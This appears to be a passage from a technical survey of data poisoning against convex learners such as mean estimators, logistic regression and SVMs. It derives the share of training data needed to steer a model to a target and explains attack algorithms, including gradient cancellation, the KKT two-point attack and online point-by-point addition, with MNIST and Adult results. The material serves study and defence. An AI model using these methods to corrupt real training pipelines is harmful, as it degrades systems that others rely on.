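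Now suppose the platform rejects any value above 10. The chosen data can no longer average more than 10, so an agent with share α can raise the mean by at most 10α and needs a 10% share to reach the target. The cap makes the critical share ten times as large, even though the clean data and the target stay the same.

A zero gradient guarantees a minimum if the loss is convex, but otherwise the point could be a local maximum. Suppose the average clean loss is ¼(θ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. The clean gradient is zero at 0, so the target θ* = 0 satisfies the equation without any chosen data. But a risk minimiser would not choose 0, because the loss is lower on either side.

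### The gradient-neutralising strategy

Hardt and colleagues turn the equation into a strategy for a collective. The members find a distribution P′ whose average gradient at θ* points exactly opposite to the clean gradient. The length of this gradient does not have to be exact, but if it is too short, the members reach the target only partway or need more members. If it is too long and everyone submits data from P′, the model overshoots.

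To prevent overshooting, each member submits a point from P′ with only a certain probability and otherwise leaves their record unchanged. Write a for the length of the clean gradient at the target, ‖g_P0(θ*)‖, and b for the length of the chosen one, ‖g_P′(θ*)‖. The probability is

p = min(1, (1/α) · a/(a + b)).

The share of the training set that comes from P′ is then αp. It never exceeds a/(a + b), the share at which the two gradients cancel.

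For the mean, the strategy works as follows when all points from P′ have the largest value that the platform allows:

| Controlled share | Largest value allowed | Probability p | Learned mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| 5% | 100 | 20% | 1 |
| 5% | 10 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 20% | 10 | 50% | 1 |

These results describe averages over the whole distribution, and a real collective's results would vary randomly around them. If 500 members of a 10,000-person platform each submit the value 100 with probability 20%, about 100 of them will do so, give or take 9. The learned mean then varies by about 0.09. The group could avoid this variation by assigning exactly 100 people to submit the value 100, or by having all 500 submit 20.

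Hardt and colleagues prove that the success score of this strategy satisfies

S ≥ (1/μ) · min(αb − (1 − α)a, 0).

The two gradients point in opposite directions, so their lengths subtract, and the mixture's gradient at θ* has length (1 − αp)a − αpb, which equals a − αp(a + b). If α is at least a/(a + b), then αp equals a/(a + b) and the gradient is zero. If α is smaller, p is 1 and a gradient of length (1 − α)a − αb remains. By strong convexity, the trained model's distance from θ* is at most 1/μ times the length of the mixture's gradient at θ*. The success score is this distance multiplied by −1.

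In the table's third row, a is 1 and b is 9. The remaining gradient has length 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so by the theorem the learned mean is at most 0.5 from the target, and its actual distance is exactly 0.5.

### The critical share

The score is zero, meaning that training ends exactly at the target, as soon as αb = (1 − α)a. Solving for α gives Hardt and colleagues' bound on the critical share:

α* ≤ ‖g_P0(θ*)‖ / (‖g_P′(θ*)‖ + ‖g_P0(θ*)‖).

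With points at 100, this is 1/(99 + 1) = 1%, and with points capped at 10, it is 1/(9 + 1) = 10%. The formula gives an upper bound because it applies to one choice of P′, and another might produce a longer gradient in the right direction.

The constant μ determines how far the model is from θ* when some gradient remains. Once the gradient is fully cancelled, μ no longer matters, and exact success requires only that the loss be strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches. If the loss is convex but not strictly so, θ* may be one of several minimisers, and the learner might pick another.

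μ matters a great deal when the agent will accept any model within distance d of the target. By the theorem, a share of (a − μd)/(a + b) is then enough, as long as the numerator is positive. In the capped example, accepting a mean of 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the share from 10% to 5%. Without strong convexity, a small remaining gradient can leave the model surprisingly far from the target. If the average loss is ¼(θ − 1)⁴ plus a slope of 0.001, the gradient at θ = 1 is only 0.001, but the minimum is 0.1 away. With a curvature of at least 1, the distance would be at most 0.001.

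However, a larger μ does not always help the agent. Strong convexity also makes the norm of the clean gradient at θ* at least μ times the distance from θ0 to θ*, so distant targets are harder to reach. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 leaves the shares unchanged, because a, b and μ all grow tenfold.

The only information the agent needs about the clean data is the clean gradient at θ*, which is a single vector.

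### Building the data for a generalised linear model

The strategy assumes that a suitable P′ exists. For generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, Hardt and colleagues give a simple recipe. These models multiply the input x by the parameters and convert the result into a predicted average label, m_θ(x). For the usual losses, the gradient on a point (x, y) is

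x · (m_θ(x) − y).

The gradient of the loss on a single example always lies along the input, pointing the same way if the prediction is above the label and the opposite way if it is below. The agent can therefore use the input x′ = −g_P0(θ*) with any label y′ lower than the target model's prediction. The gradient on this example then points directly against the clean gradient, g_P0(θ*).

For example, suppose the clean gradient of a linear regression at θ* is (0.3, −0.4), and the agent chooses the input (−0.3, 0.4), for which the target model predicts 0.2. With a 2% share, the agent's gradient must be 49 times as long as the clean one, so the label must be 49 below the prediction, at −48.8. Repeating this point until it fills the agent's share makes θ* the minimiser. An agent with a smaller share needs only a more extreme label.

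In logistic regression the labels are 0 or 1, so the difference between prediction and label is always less than 1. If the agent uses exactly x′ = −g_P0(θ*) with the label 0, its gradient is therefore shorter than the clean one, and by the critical-share formula it needs more than 50% of the data. An agent with a minority share needs a longer x′. If the target model predicts label 1 for x′, lengthening x′ moves the predicted probability towards 1, and the gradient keeps growing with the input. If the target model predicts label 0, lengthening x′ moves the probability towards 0, the label that the agent supplies, and the gradient eventually shrinks. This is one reason why an agent with a small share cannot reach some targets, whatever data it uses.

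Members of a collective may be unable to change their labels. In Hardt and colleagues' version for this case, a member submits x′ as their input if their own label is lower than the target's prediction for x′. The other members submit an input of all zeros, on which the gradient is zero. This strategy works as long as some members have suitable labels, but if only 30% do, the members' average gradient is 30% as long as it would be if all of them did.

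The recipe also assumes that the agent can set every coordinate of the input freely. A model with an intercept has one input coordinate fixed at 1, and image pixels cannot be negative. If the learner uses a penalty, the agent has to offset both the penalty's gradient and the clean data's gradient. The cancellation equation still applies in all these cases, but a single point may not be enough to satisfy it.

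### Why targets that look good on clean data are cheap

The clean data enter the critical-share formula only through a, the length of their gradient at the target. When a is much smaller than b, the critical share is roughly a/b, so a target where the clean gradient is half as long needs about half the share. Hardt and colleagues similarly say that the closer to optimal a target looks to the learner on the clean distribution, the easier it is to reach.

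If the clean loss is smooth and is low at θ*, then a is small. A gradient descent step of size 1/β from θ* lowers a β-smooth loss by at least a²/(2β). The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so a² is at most 2β times the amount by which the clean loss at θ* exceeds its value at θ0. In the mean example, a target of 0.1 has an excess loss of 0.005, so a is at most 0.1. With values capped at 10, this target requires a 1% share, compared with 10% for a target of 1.

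A target far from the clean model can require only a small share of the data if the clean gradient there is small. For example, a model with two weights might have a clean loss with a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second, as can happen when two features are almost proportional. Moving the first weight by 1 from the clean minimum produces a clean gradient of 1, while moving the second by 1 produces a gradient of 0.01. If the agent can create an opposing gradient of length 9 in either case, it needs a 10% share to reach the first target and about 0.11% to reach the second. The clean data only weakly constrain the second weight, so the agent's points can largely determine it.

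Without smoothness, even a target very close to the clean model can require a large share of the data. Suppose the learner uses the absolute loss |θ − z|, which makes it estimate the median, and all the clean data are at 0. The clean gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at θ = 0, so a is 1 for any positive target, and b cannot exceed 1 because the slope of the absolute loss is never steeper than that. The critical share is therefore 50% whether the target is 0.001 or 1,000. If the clean data are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, their average loss is smooth even though the loss on each point has a kink, and the critical share for a target of 0.1 is about 9%.

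### Reaching a chosen gain in utility

A collective that measures success by a utility function u instead of the distance to a target needs to know what share of the training data is enough to raise u by U above its value at the clean model.

Hardt and colleagues reduce this to the previous problem by choosing a target. The target lies a distance U/‖∇u(θ0)‖ from θ0 in the direction of the gradient ∇u(θ0), along which the utility u rises fastest. The tangent to u at θ0 rises by exactly U over that distance. If u is convex, it never falls below this tangent, so moving to the target raises utility by at least U.

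Smoothness then limits the clean gradient at this target. It is zero at θ0 and can grow by at most β per unit of distance, so at θ* it is at most βU/‖∇u(θ0)‖. Putting this into the critical-share formula gives

α* ≤ βU / (G‖∇u(θ0)‖ + βU).

Here G is the shortest gradient of the collective's neutralising data across all models within the same distance of θ0. It serves as a guaranteed value for b.

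If utility equals the estimated mean and the collective wants a gain of 1, then β, U and ‖∇u(θ0)‖ are all 1. With values capped at 10, G is 9 and the share is again 10%. If each unit of the mean adds five units of utility, the collective needs to raise the mean by only 0.2, so G is 9.8 and the share falls to 1/(49 + 1) = 2%.

The result does not cover utilities with diminishing returns, because their graphs lie below the tangent and the step may bring less than the desired gain. It can also overstate the share a collective needs, because the target depends only on the direction in which utility rises fastest, not on how quickly the clean gradient grows in that direction. In the model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, suppose utility is the sum of the two weights and the collective wants a gain of 1. The rule raises both weights by ½, which produces a clean gradient of about 0.5. Raising only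 the second weight by 1 brings the same gain with a clean gradient of 0.01. If the opposing gradient again has length 9, the required share drops from about 5.3% to 0.11%.

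## Which targets are out of reach: thresholds and lower bounds

Hardt and colleagues' critical-share formula gives a share sufficient to reach a target, because it starts from one particular choice of data. Proving that a target is out of reach is harder, since the proof has to rule out every choice of data. Lu and colleagues do this by considering all the gradients that an agent's data could produce at the target.

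### The reachability condition

Let G be the set of average gradients at θ* that the agent can produce with the data it is allowed to submit. Lu and colleagues' theorem is that θ* is reachable with share α if and only if zero belongs to the set

{(1 − α) g_P0(θ*) + αg, for every g in G}.

This applies the cancellation equation to all possible data. If the clean gradient has length a, and the longest vector in G that points directly against it has length b, the critical share is a/(a + b). In the mean example with values capped at 10, no data can produce a gradient below 1 − 10 = −9 at the target of 1, so the 10% share is necessary as well as sufficient.

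If an agent can reach a target with one share of the training data, it can also reach it with any larger share, provided it may fill the surplus with ordinary clean data. So each target has a single threshold. If G does not contain zero, the agent cannot reach the target even by writing the entire training set.

As before, a zero gradient guarantees a minimum only if the loss is convex.

### Least squares and the breakdown point

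In least-squares regression, the agent can use Hardt and colleagues' recipe for generalised linear models to produce any gradient v, by submitting the input v with a label 1 below the target's prediction. If inputs and labels are unlimited, G is therefore the whole space, and every target is reachable with any share above zero. A penalty on the weights does not change this, because it only adds a fixed vector for the agent to cancel.

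Statisticians measure an estimator's vulnerability to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Hampel introduced the term in 1971, extending an idea of Hodges. Rousseeuw (1984) explains in *Least Median of Squares Regression* that least squares on n points has a breakdown point of 1/n, which tends to 0% as the dataset grows. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. No estimator can do better, because with more contamination than that, the good part of the sample can't be distinguished from the bad.

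Using the absolute error instead of the squared error in regression limits the influence of an extreme label, but a point with an extreme input, called a leverage point, can still pull the fitted line towards it. Regression therefore does not get the protection that the median has. Huber's method, which caps the influence of large errors, has the same weakness. *A Polynomial-time Form of Robust Regression* (Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans, 2012) reports that the regression methods then available either were NP-hard to compute or let a single leverage point have unlimited influence. Rousseeuw's method achieves a 50% breakdown point by minimising the median of the squared errors, so it is not a risk minimiser in the sense used here.

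Reachability is the more specific question of whether the agent can move the model to a chosen target. *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, shows that for regression with an unbounded convex loss and unrestricted data, the agent can reach every target with any positive share of the training data.

The two questions can have different answers if the model has an intercept, whose input is always 1. With the absolute error, one point can contribute at most 1 to the intercept's part of the gradient. If the target line runs above every clean point, each clean point contributes 1, and the agent must control half the training set to balance them. The breakdown point is still zero, because a leverage point can make the slope as large as the agent likes.

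### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression has a threshold because a classifier's labels cannot be made more extreme. The labels are −1 and 1, and z is a point's label multiplied by its features. With weights w and no intercept, the margin t = w·z is positive when the model classifies the point correctly. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and its gradient is −z/(1 + e^t).

Now take the dot product of this gradient with w, which gives −t/(1 + e^t). This is the rate at which the loss on the point changes as all the weights grow in proportion. If g is the average gradient of the clean data at the target w, then cancellation requires

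(1 − α)(w·g) = α × (the average of t/(1 + e^t) over the agent's points).

If w·g is positive, the clean data push the model toward a smaller version of the target, so the agent needs points that push it toward a larger one. Only points that the target classifies correctly do so, and their effect is limited. A point with margin t has an effect of t/(1 + e^t), which is small when t is small and also when t is large, because the target then already fits the point well and the gradient almost vanishes. The effect is greatest at t ≈ 1.278, where e^t(t − 1) = 1, and its value there is t − 1 ≈ 0.278 (exactly W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function, the inverse of xe^x). The most useful points for the agent are therefore those whose labels have a probability of 78% under the target.

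Since the average on the right cannot exceed 0.278, the ratio ε of added to clean data must satisfy

ε ≥ (w·g)/0.278, or equivalently α ≥ (w·g)/(w·g + 0.278).

With unlimited features, this share is also enough. The agent can repeat the single point z = t·g/(w·g), whose gradient points opposite to g, and choose t so that the gradient has the right length.

If w·g is negative, the agent has to pull the weights inward, and there is no threshold because a point that the target misclassifies pulls harder the further out it lies, without limit. This case includes the clean model θ0 multiplied by any factor between 0 and 1.

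*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that outliers have the same lopsided effect on ordinary logistic regression. If the two clean classes overlap, a fixed number of added outliers cannot push the parameters beyond a certain bound, however extreme the outliers are. But two outliers per feature can shrink the slopes as close to zero as desired. The proof places both outliers at the same distant position on the feature's axis and gives them opposite labels. A model with a noticeable slope on that feature then gives a very low probability to the correct label of at least one outlier, which makes its total loss higher than if it gave every point a probability of 50%.

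In one example from Croux and colleagues, adding a single badly placed point to 39 observations, 2.5% of the total, drove both slopes towards zero and the rate of correct classifications close to 50%. They add that such a collapse is hard to detect because the standard errors do not become very large. Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, call it "implosion" and show that methods that discard variables with small coefficients can then miss relevant ones.

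A penalty on the weights makes some targets unreachable, whatever share of the training data is controlled. If the learner adds (μ/2)‖w‖² to the logistic loss, the gradient is zero only when μ‖w‖² equals the average of t/(1 + e^t) over the training set, where t is each example's margin (its label, ±1, times its score). That average is at most 0.278, so no training set can produce a weight vector longer than √(0.278/μ), or about 5.3 when μ = 0.01.

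The constant depends on the loss. For the hinge loss without a penalty, it is 1 instead of 0.278, because a correctly classified point keeps its full gradient until its margin reaches 1. Lu and colleagues also construct a loss that gives every correctly classified point zero loss and zero gradient, which makes the constant 0. With this loss, no share below 100% can reach a target that misclassifies even one clean point. They note that this loss is not sensible in practice.

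### An example with one feature

Suppose a logistic regression model has one weight and no intercept or penalty, and every clean point has label times feature equal to 1. Any positive weight then classifies all the clean data correctly, while any negative weight misclassifies all of it. Training on the clean data alone would increase the weight without limit, because a larger weight always lowers the loss. If the training data also include points whose label times feature is negative, the loss on the combined data has its minimum at a finite weight.

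At a target weight of −1, the clean gradient is −1/(1 + e^(−1)) = −0.731, so w·g = 0.731. The threshold is ε = 0.731/0.278 ≈ 2.63, so the agent must supply 72% of the training set. The table gives the critical share for three targets, with and without limits on the size of the feature.

| Target weight | Critical share, unlimited feature | Agent's point (label × feature) | Critical share, feature at most 10 | Critical share, feature at most 1 |
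|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 72.4% | −1.28 | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| −0.1 | 15.9% | −12.8 | 16.3% | 52.5% |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | −128 | 9.6% | 50.2% |

A weight of −0.01 is enough to reverse every prediction, and with unlimited features the agent needs to control only 1.8% of the data to reach it. The model's predictions then have little confidence, with the correct label of each clean point given a probability of 49.75%. A weight of −1 lowers that probability to 27% but requires a share of the data 40 times as large.

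The attack that needs only a small share of the data depends on a point at −128, far outside the clean data. If the platform rejects features larger than 1 in size, the agent's best point is −1, which pulls with a strength of 0.4975 against the clean data's 0.5025. The agent then needs slightly more than half the training set. More generally, if no feature can exceed c in size, an agent must control more than 1/(1 + c) of the data to make the weight negative. Lowering the limit from 100 to 1 raises this minimum from about 1% to 50%, so limiting feature size can matter as much as limiting the agent's share. For the target of −1, however, the limit hardly matters because the agent's best point is already close to the clean data.

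Scaling down a target works the same way for linear classifiers with many features. Multiplying all the weights by a small positive number brings w·g close to zero without changing any label. With unlimited features, the threshold therefore limits how confident a reachable model can be, but it does not rule out any pattern of labels that a linear model can produce.

Lu and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model for MNIST. Halving the target's weights left its accuracy unchanged, but with the halved target, a 2.9% share lowered the trained model's accuracy by 44.11 percentage points instead of 22.97. In a separate test with a 9.1% share, restricting the agent's images to the range of the clean data reduced the accuracy loss from 63.83 points to 26.77. Under such restrictions, the share given by the formula with 0.278 is still necessary, but the true critical share may be much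 higher.

### More than two classes

With c classes, the target has a vector of weights for each class, and the clean gradient has the same shape. Multiplying the cancellation equation by the target's weights gives c² separate equations, arranged in a square. Lu and colleagues add up the c equations on the diagonal to get a condition on a single number:

ε ≥ s / W((c − 1)/e).

Here s is the sum of each target weight times the matching entry of the clean gradient. The denominator is 0.278 for two classes and about 1.10 for ten. The inequality is necessary, but a target can satisfy it and still be unreachable, because an agent's data might balance the diagonal in total without cancelling each entry.

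The bound also becomes looser as the number of classes grows. For the MNIST target that would lower accuracy by 70.87 points, the ten-class formula gives a minimum ratio of about 0.29, or the share of about 22% mentioned earlier. The two-class constant gives a ratio of 1.15, or a share of 53%. Lu and colleagues report the larger number in their experiments because they found it a better guide to when their attack succeeds, but it is not a proved limit for ten classes. The theory does not settle whether an agent with 40% of the data could reach the target exactly.

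The same calculation can be applied to the last layer of a neural network, where it is again necessary but not sufficient.

### A lower bound on the number of added points

Suya and colleagues prove a different kind of bound, which compares losses instead of gradients. Suppose another model θ has a lower loss on the clean data than the target does. The agent has to add enough points to close that gap, and each point can narrow it by only a limited amount. With too few added points, θ still has the lower total loss, so a risk minimiser would not pick the target.

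Let A be the amount by which the rival's average loss on the clean data is below the target's. Let B be the largest amount, over all points the agent could submit, by which the rival's loss is above the target's. Both losses include any penalty. If there are n clean points, the number of added points must be at least

n × A/B.

Every rival gives a valid bound, and the rival with the largest A/B gives the tightest one. As a share of the training set, the bound is A/(A + B), which has the same form as the critical-share formula but uses differences in loss instead of gradient lengths.

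In the one-feature example with a target of −1 and no limit on the feature, a rival weight of 0 has a clean loss of 0.693, compared with the target's 1.313, so A is 0.620. The loss on an added point can be at most 0.693 lower under the target than under this rival, which gives a bound of ε ≥ 0.89. A rival of −0.5 raises the bound to 1.80, and a rival of −0.99 raises it to 2.61. As the rival approaches the target, the bound approaches 2.63, the threshold from Lu and colleagues' formula. The strongest bounds here therefore come from rivals that are slightly less confident copies of the target. A rival with a positive weight gives no useful bound, because its loss on a sufficiently extreme point can exceed the target's by any amount.

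Suya and colleagues used the bound to judge how efficient their attack was. They computed it for the models the attack produced, using the intermediate models from the same run as rivals. For support vector machines on the Adult income data, the bound was between 86% and 89% of the number of points the attack added. In one case the attack added 1,866 points to 15,682 clean ones, and no attack could have produced the same model with fewer than about 1,667. The bound was half to four-fifths of the number added on the digits 1 and 7, and about half on the dog and fish images. In those cases a more efficient attack might exist, or a rival they didn't check might give a higher bound.

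They also derive a version of the bound for an agent who only needs to get close to the target. This version subtracts an allowance from A and adds the same allowance to B. The allowance grows with the permitted distance and the size of the penalty. If it is larger than A for every rival, the bound gives no information.

### How the two results compare

Lu and colleagues' threshold is much easier to compute than Suya and colleagues' bound. It takes one pass over the clean data to find the gradient at the target, and no training. The bound requires a search over rivals and, for each one, a search for the point that most favours the target. For logistic regression, that second search may miss the best point, as it may when estimating the loss-based distance. Underestimating B would make the bound too high and therefore invalid, so Suya and colleagues reported bounds only for support vector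 machines.

For two-class linear models with unrestricted data, Lu and colleagues' condition is necessary and sufficient, so it also identifies targets that are within reach. Suya and colleagues' theorem gives only a lower bound, but it automatically accounts for limits on the data, because B is a maximum over the points that the agent may submit. Accounting for those limits with gradients requires returning to the set G and working out which gradients the permitted points can produce.

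Suya and colleagues assume a convex loss throughout their paper, but their lower bound requires only that the learner picks the model with the lowest total loss. Lu and colleagues replace that requirement with a zero gradient, so their condition also applies to learners that stop at a local minimum. Both results assume that the clean data are fixed and known, and both concern reaching the target exactly unless one adds a tolerance.

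### Harm without reaching the target

In the one-feature example, an agent with a 10% share and unlimited features who wants a weight of −1 can push it no lower than about −0.06. The weight misses the target by 0.94, but the trained model still gets every clean point wrong.

The same thing happened with real data when Lu and colleagues compared their thresholds with the number of points that Suya and colleagues' attack had used. The models were logistic regressions that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with three targets of increasing error:

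| Target's accuracy | Share needed for the exact target | Share the attack used | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.7% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 95.2% |
| 89.0% | 14.6% | 13.9% | 90.4% |
| 84.5% | 23.8% | 23.1% | 87.1% |

The attack used less than the necessary share each time. This does not contradict the theorem, because Suya and colleagues stopped the attack once the estimated loss-based distance to the target was 0.1, so the trained models only approximated the targets. The clean model's accuracy was 99.1%, and the trained models still lost most of the accuracy that the targets would have lost.

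When many models would do the same harm, the lowest threshold among them is the one that matters, and it can be far below the threshold for the model an agent chose. In the one-feature example, the lowest threshold for reversing the predictions is 1/(1 + c) if features cannot exceed c, and zero if they are unlimited.

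## Finding the data: algorithms that turn a target model into training points

An agent who knows that a target is reachable still has to find the data that will steer the model there. When the platform restricts what people may submit, the agent has to search for permitted points whose gradients add up to the right vector.

A search that aims directly at some harm has to take retraining into account at every step. Yu (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, a set of lecture slides, writes the task as one optimisation nested inside another:

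maximise L(θ̂) over the chosen data, where θ̂ minimises the training loss on the clean and chosen data together.

Here L is the loss that the agent wants to raise. To improve a point by small steps, the agent must know how the trained parameters change when the point moves, and this relationship itself changes as the parameters do. Koh and colleagues built an attack that works this way. In each round, it retrains the model, multiplies a vector by the inverse Hessian, moves the points, and returns any that have left the permitted region. This is slow for large models. Yu lists a nested attack that took 162 hours on the image network ResNet-18 and lowered its accuracy by 5.54 percentage points with a 2.9% share.

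Fixing a target θ* removes the inner problem, and for convex learners there are several ways to find data that produces it.

### The KKT attack: two points and no retraining

The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues takes its name from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which an optimum must satisfy. For a differentiable convex loss without constraints on the parameters, they reduce to the cancellation equation. In terms of the ratio ε of added to clean points, the equation is

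g_P0(θ*) + ε g_P′(θ*) = 0.

The attack looks for permitted points that make the left side as short as possible.

The agent still has to place hundreds or thousands of points. Koh and colleagues prove that for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, if some set of added points makes the learner choose θ*, then copies of just two distinct points, one for each label, can do the same without increasing the total number. The theorem requires the permitted inputs for each label to form a convex set, meaning that the average of any permitted inputs is also permitted. The number of copies may be fractional, in which case the agent has to round it.

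The hinge loss shows why this works. A point that the target classifies correctly with a margin above 1 has no gradient, so the agent can leave it out. Every other point with input x and label +1 contributes −x to the total gradient. Ten such points contribute the same gradient as ten copies of their average, which is also a permitted input with a margin of at most 1, so the agent can use the copies instead. The same argument applies to points with label −1.

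In logistic regression, points pull on the model with different strengths, so the agent has to merge them using an average weighted toward the stronger ones. The merged point pulls at least as hard as the originals did on average, so the agent never needs more copies than before. For example, about 1.1 copies of a point with margin 0.14 can replace two points with the same label and margins of 0 and 4.

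The theorem limits the number of different points, not the share of the training set they fill. Its benefit is a much smaller search. For a support vector machine, the problem becomes

minimise ‖g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖ over the two inputs x₊ and x₋,

where g is the clean gradient plus the penalty's gradient, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of added data with each label. Both points must have a margin of at most 1 under the target, so that they lie on the sloping part of the hinge. If ε₊ and ε₋ are fixed and the permitted sets are convex, this is a convex problem that standard software solves. The attack tries a range of splits between the two labels, retrains the model for each, and keeps the split that gives the highest test error.

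With logistic regression, the problem is no longer convex, because moving a point changes both the direction and the strength of its pull on the model. When features must be whole numbers, such as word counts, Koh and colleagues solve the problem with fractional values and then randomly round each value up or down, with probabilities that preserve the average.

Koh and colleagues create the target model for the attack by training on deliberately mislabelled data. They take test points on which the clean model has a high loss, flip their labels, add several copies to the clean data, and train on the result. Training on the flipped labels causes the new model to make mistakes. Because the clean model tends to have a low loss on the flipped points already, the new model does not have to differ much from it to fit them.

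Their argument shows that the target's average clean loss exceeds the minimum by at most the ratio of flipped to clean points times the clean model's average loss on the flipped points. If the flipped points amount to 5% of the clean data and that average loss is 0.5, the excess is at most 0.025. A low clean loss does not guarantee that the agent can reach the target, so Koh and colleagues generate many candidate targets this way, run the attack on each, and keep the most harmful result.

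### Adding the point where the losses differ most

Suya and colleagues build the data one point at a time. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and the points added so far.
2. Find the permitted point on which the loss of θ_t exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the training set.

Each round adds the point where the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. That difference, computed in step 2, is the loss-based distance D(θ_t, θ*), so the agent knows in every round how far the current model is from the target. It can stop at a chosen distance without deciding on the number of points in advance.

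Suppose the model estimates a mean, the clean data are 900 values that average 0, the platform accepts values between −10 and 10, and the target is 1. As long as the current mean is below 1, the loss difference is largest at 10, so the algorithm keeps adding 10s. After it adds 100 of them, the total is 1,000 over 1,000 points, and the mean is exactly 1. The agent then controls 10% of the training set, which is the critical share for this target. If no whole number of 10s gave a mean of exactly 1, the mean would slightly overshoot, the algorithm would add a −10, and the estimate would keep moving above and below the target by smaller amounts as the dataset grew.

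Step 2 can be hard. For a support vector machine, the difference between two hinge losses consists of linear pieces, and Suya and colleagues search each piece exactly. For logistic regression, they take gradient steps from several random starting points, which may miss the best point. They argue that similar convergence guarantees hold if the loss difference found is always at least some constant fraction of the maximum.

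Step 1 requires retraining the model for every added point. Adding two copies of each point roughly halved the running time on the digits 1 and 7 and lowered the attack's success by at most 0.7%.

### Why the algorithm converges

The proof treats the procedure as a problem in online learning, the study of learners that make repeated decisions. In each round, an online learner picks a model, then sees that round's loss function and incurs the model's loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A simple strategy called follow-the-leader always picks the model with the lowest total loss so far.

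Retraining the model after every added point is the same as running the follow-the-leader algorithm. The loss function in the first round is the total loss on the clean data, and in each later round it is the loss on one added point. The agent chooses these points and therefore the loss functions the learner faces in the later rounds.

Let R(T) be an upper bound on the regret after T added points, and let E be the amount by which the target's total loss on the clean data exceeds the clean model's. The target cannot do better than the best model in hindsight, so the learner's total loss exceeds the target's by at most R(T). On each added point, the learner pays D(θ_t, θ*) more than the target, because the agent chose the point where the difference was largest. Without a penalty term, it follows that

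D(θ_1, θ*) + … + D(θ_T, θ*) ≤ R(T) + E.

The T models are therefore at most (R(T) + E)/T from the target on average, so at least one of them is within that distance.

With a penalty term, E also includes the difference between the models' penalties, and the bound becomes (R(T) + E)/(γT), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For a support vector machine with penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² and unlimited inputs, Suya and colleagues show that γ is at least 1 − μ‖θ*‖². The guarantee is therefore weaker for targets with large weights.

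The bound shrinks to zero only if the regret grows more slowly than T, and strong convexity ensures this. When the training set already has n clean points and t added ones, one more point can move the trained model by at most about G/(μ(n + t)), where G is the largest gradient norm of any point. This follows from the same reasoning as the sensitivity bound, with 1/(n + t) as the share. Fitting the new point therefore lowers its loss by at most G times that distance, or G²/(μ(n + t)). Summing over T points bounds the regret by roughly (G²/μ) log(1 + T/n), which grows logarithmically in T.

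The loss-based distance of the best model therefore falls at least as fast as (log T)/T, up to a constant. In their conference slides, Suya and colleagues state this rate for strongly convex losses with bounded gradients. The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, with the distance inversely proportional to the square root of the number of added points.

The two rates are compatible, since a quantity that shrinks like log T/T also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The same proof would give the slower rate if the regret were of order √T, the usual guarantee for online learning with convex losses that are not strongly convex. Suya and colleagues note in the appendix that a regret of this order would be enough for convergence, which probably explains the slower rate in the abstract, though they do not state the connection. Ignoring constants, 10,000 points give a distance of about 0.0009 at the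 faster rate and 0.01 at the slower one.

For some convex losses, follow-the-leader's regret grows faster than √T. If the losses are linear, one new point can move the minimiser from one end of the permitted range to the other, and the regret can grow in proportion to T. The penalty term prevents such jumps.

The theorem can greatly overstate the number of points an agent needs. In the mean example, E is 450 and the regret over 100 points is about 5, so the theorem guarantees only that some model in the run comes within a loss-based distance of 4.55. The actual distance starts at 9.5 and reaches zero after the hundredth point. The bound is loose because it limits the average over the whole run, including the early models still far from the target.

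### Tests on income records and digits

Suya and colleagues compared their algorithm with the KKT attack by giving both the same targets and the same number of points. One set of tests used the Adult targets, each of which labels everyone in one low-income group as high-income. They ran their algorithm until it came close to the target, then ran the KKT attack with various fractions of the number of points their algorithm had used. The table shows the accuracy that remained on two of the groups; lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

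| Fraction of points used | SVM, KKT attack | SVM, one point at a time | Logistic regression, KKT attack | Logistic regression, one point at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| 40% | 65.4% | 51.6% | 97.2% | 79.0% |
| 60% | 14.9% | 35.6% | 96.7% | 34.1% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| 100% | 15.4% | 0.5% | 95.8% | 0.5% |

The full number of points was 1,866 for the support vector machine (SVM) and 1,630 for logistic regression, or 10.6% and 9.4% of the training set. On the SVM, the KKT attack did better at some intermediate sizes, but its results were erratic and got worse between 80% and 100% of the points. On logistic regression, it barely worked. Suya and colleagues attribute this to the loss of convexity, which makes the attack's optimisation problem very hard to solve. They also suggest that the KKT attack suffers from trying to produce the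 exact target with too few points, while their own algorithm only aims to get closer to the target with each point.

The contrast was similar for the digits 1 and 7. For the logistic regression target with 84.5% accuracy, the KKT attack left the model at 97.1%, compared with 87.1% for adding points one at a time. On the support vector machine, neither method was consistently better. With the most harmful target, the KKT attack did more damage, leaving accuracy at 82.7%, compared with 85.9% for adding points one at a time.

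A lower bound on the number of added points shows how much an algorithm could still improve. For the Adult group in the table, no method could have produced the same support vector machine with fewer than about 1,667 points, so the 1,866 that the algorithm used were close to optimal. For the digits and a target with about 5% error, the algorithm used 1,737 points (11.8% of the training set), while the bound was only 874 (6.3%). The bound peaked in the middle of the run, so running the algorithm for longer would not have raised it. Suya and colleagues took the gap as a sign that more efficient attacks probably exist for the digits, though they also acknowledge in their slides that the bound may be loose.

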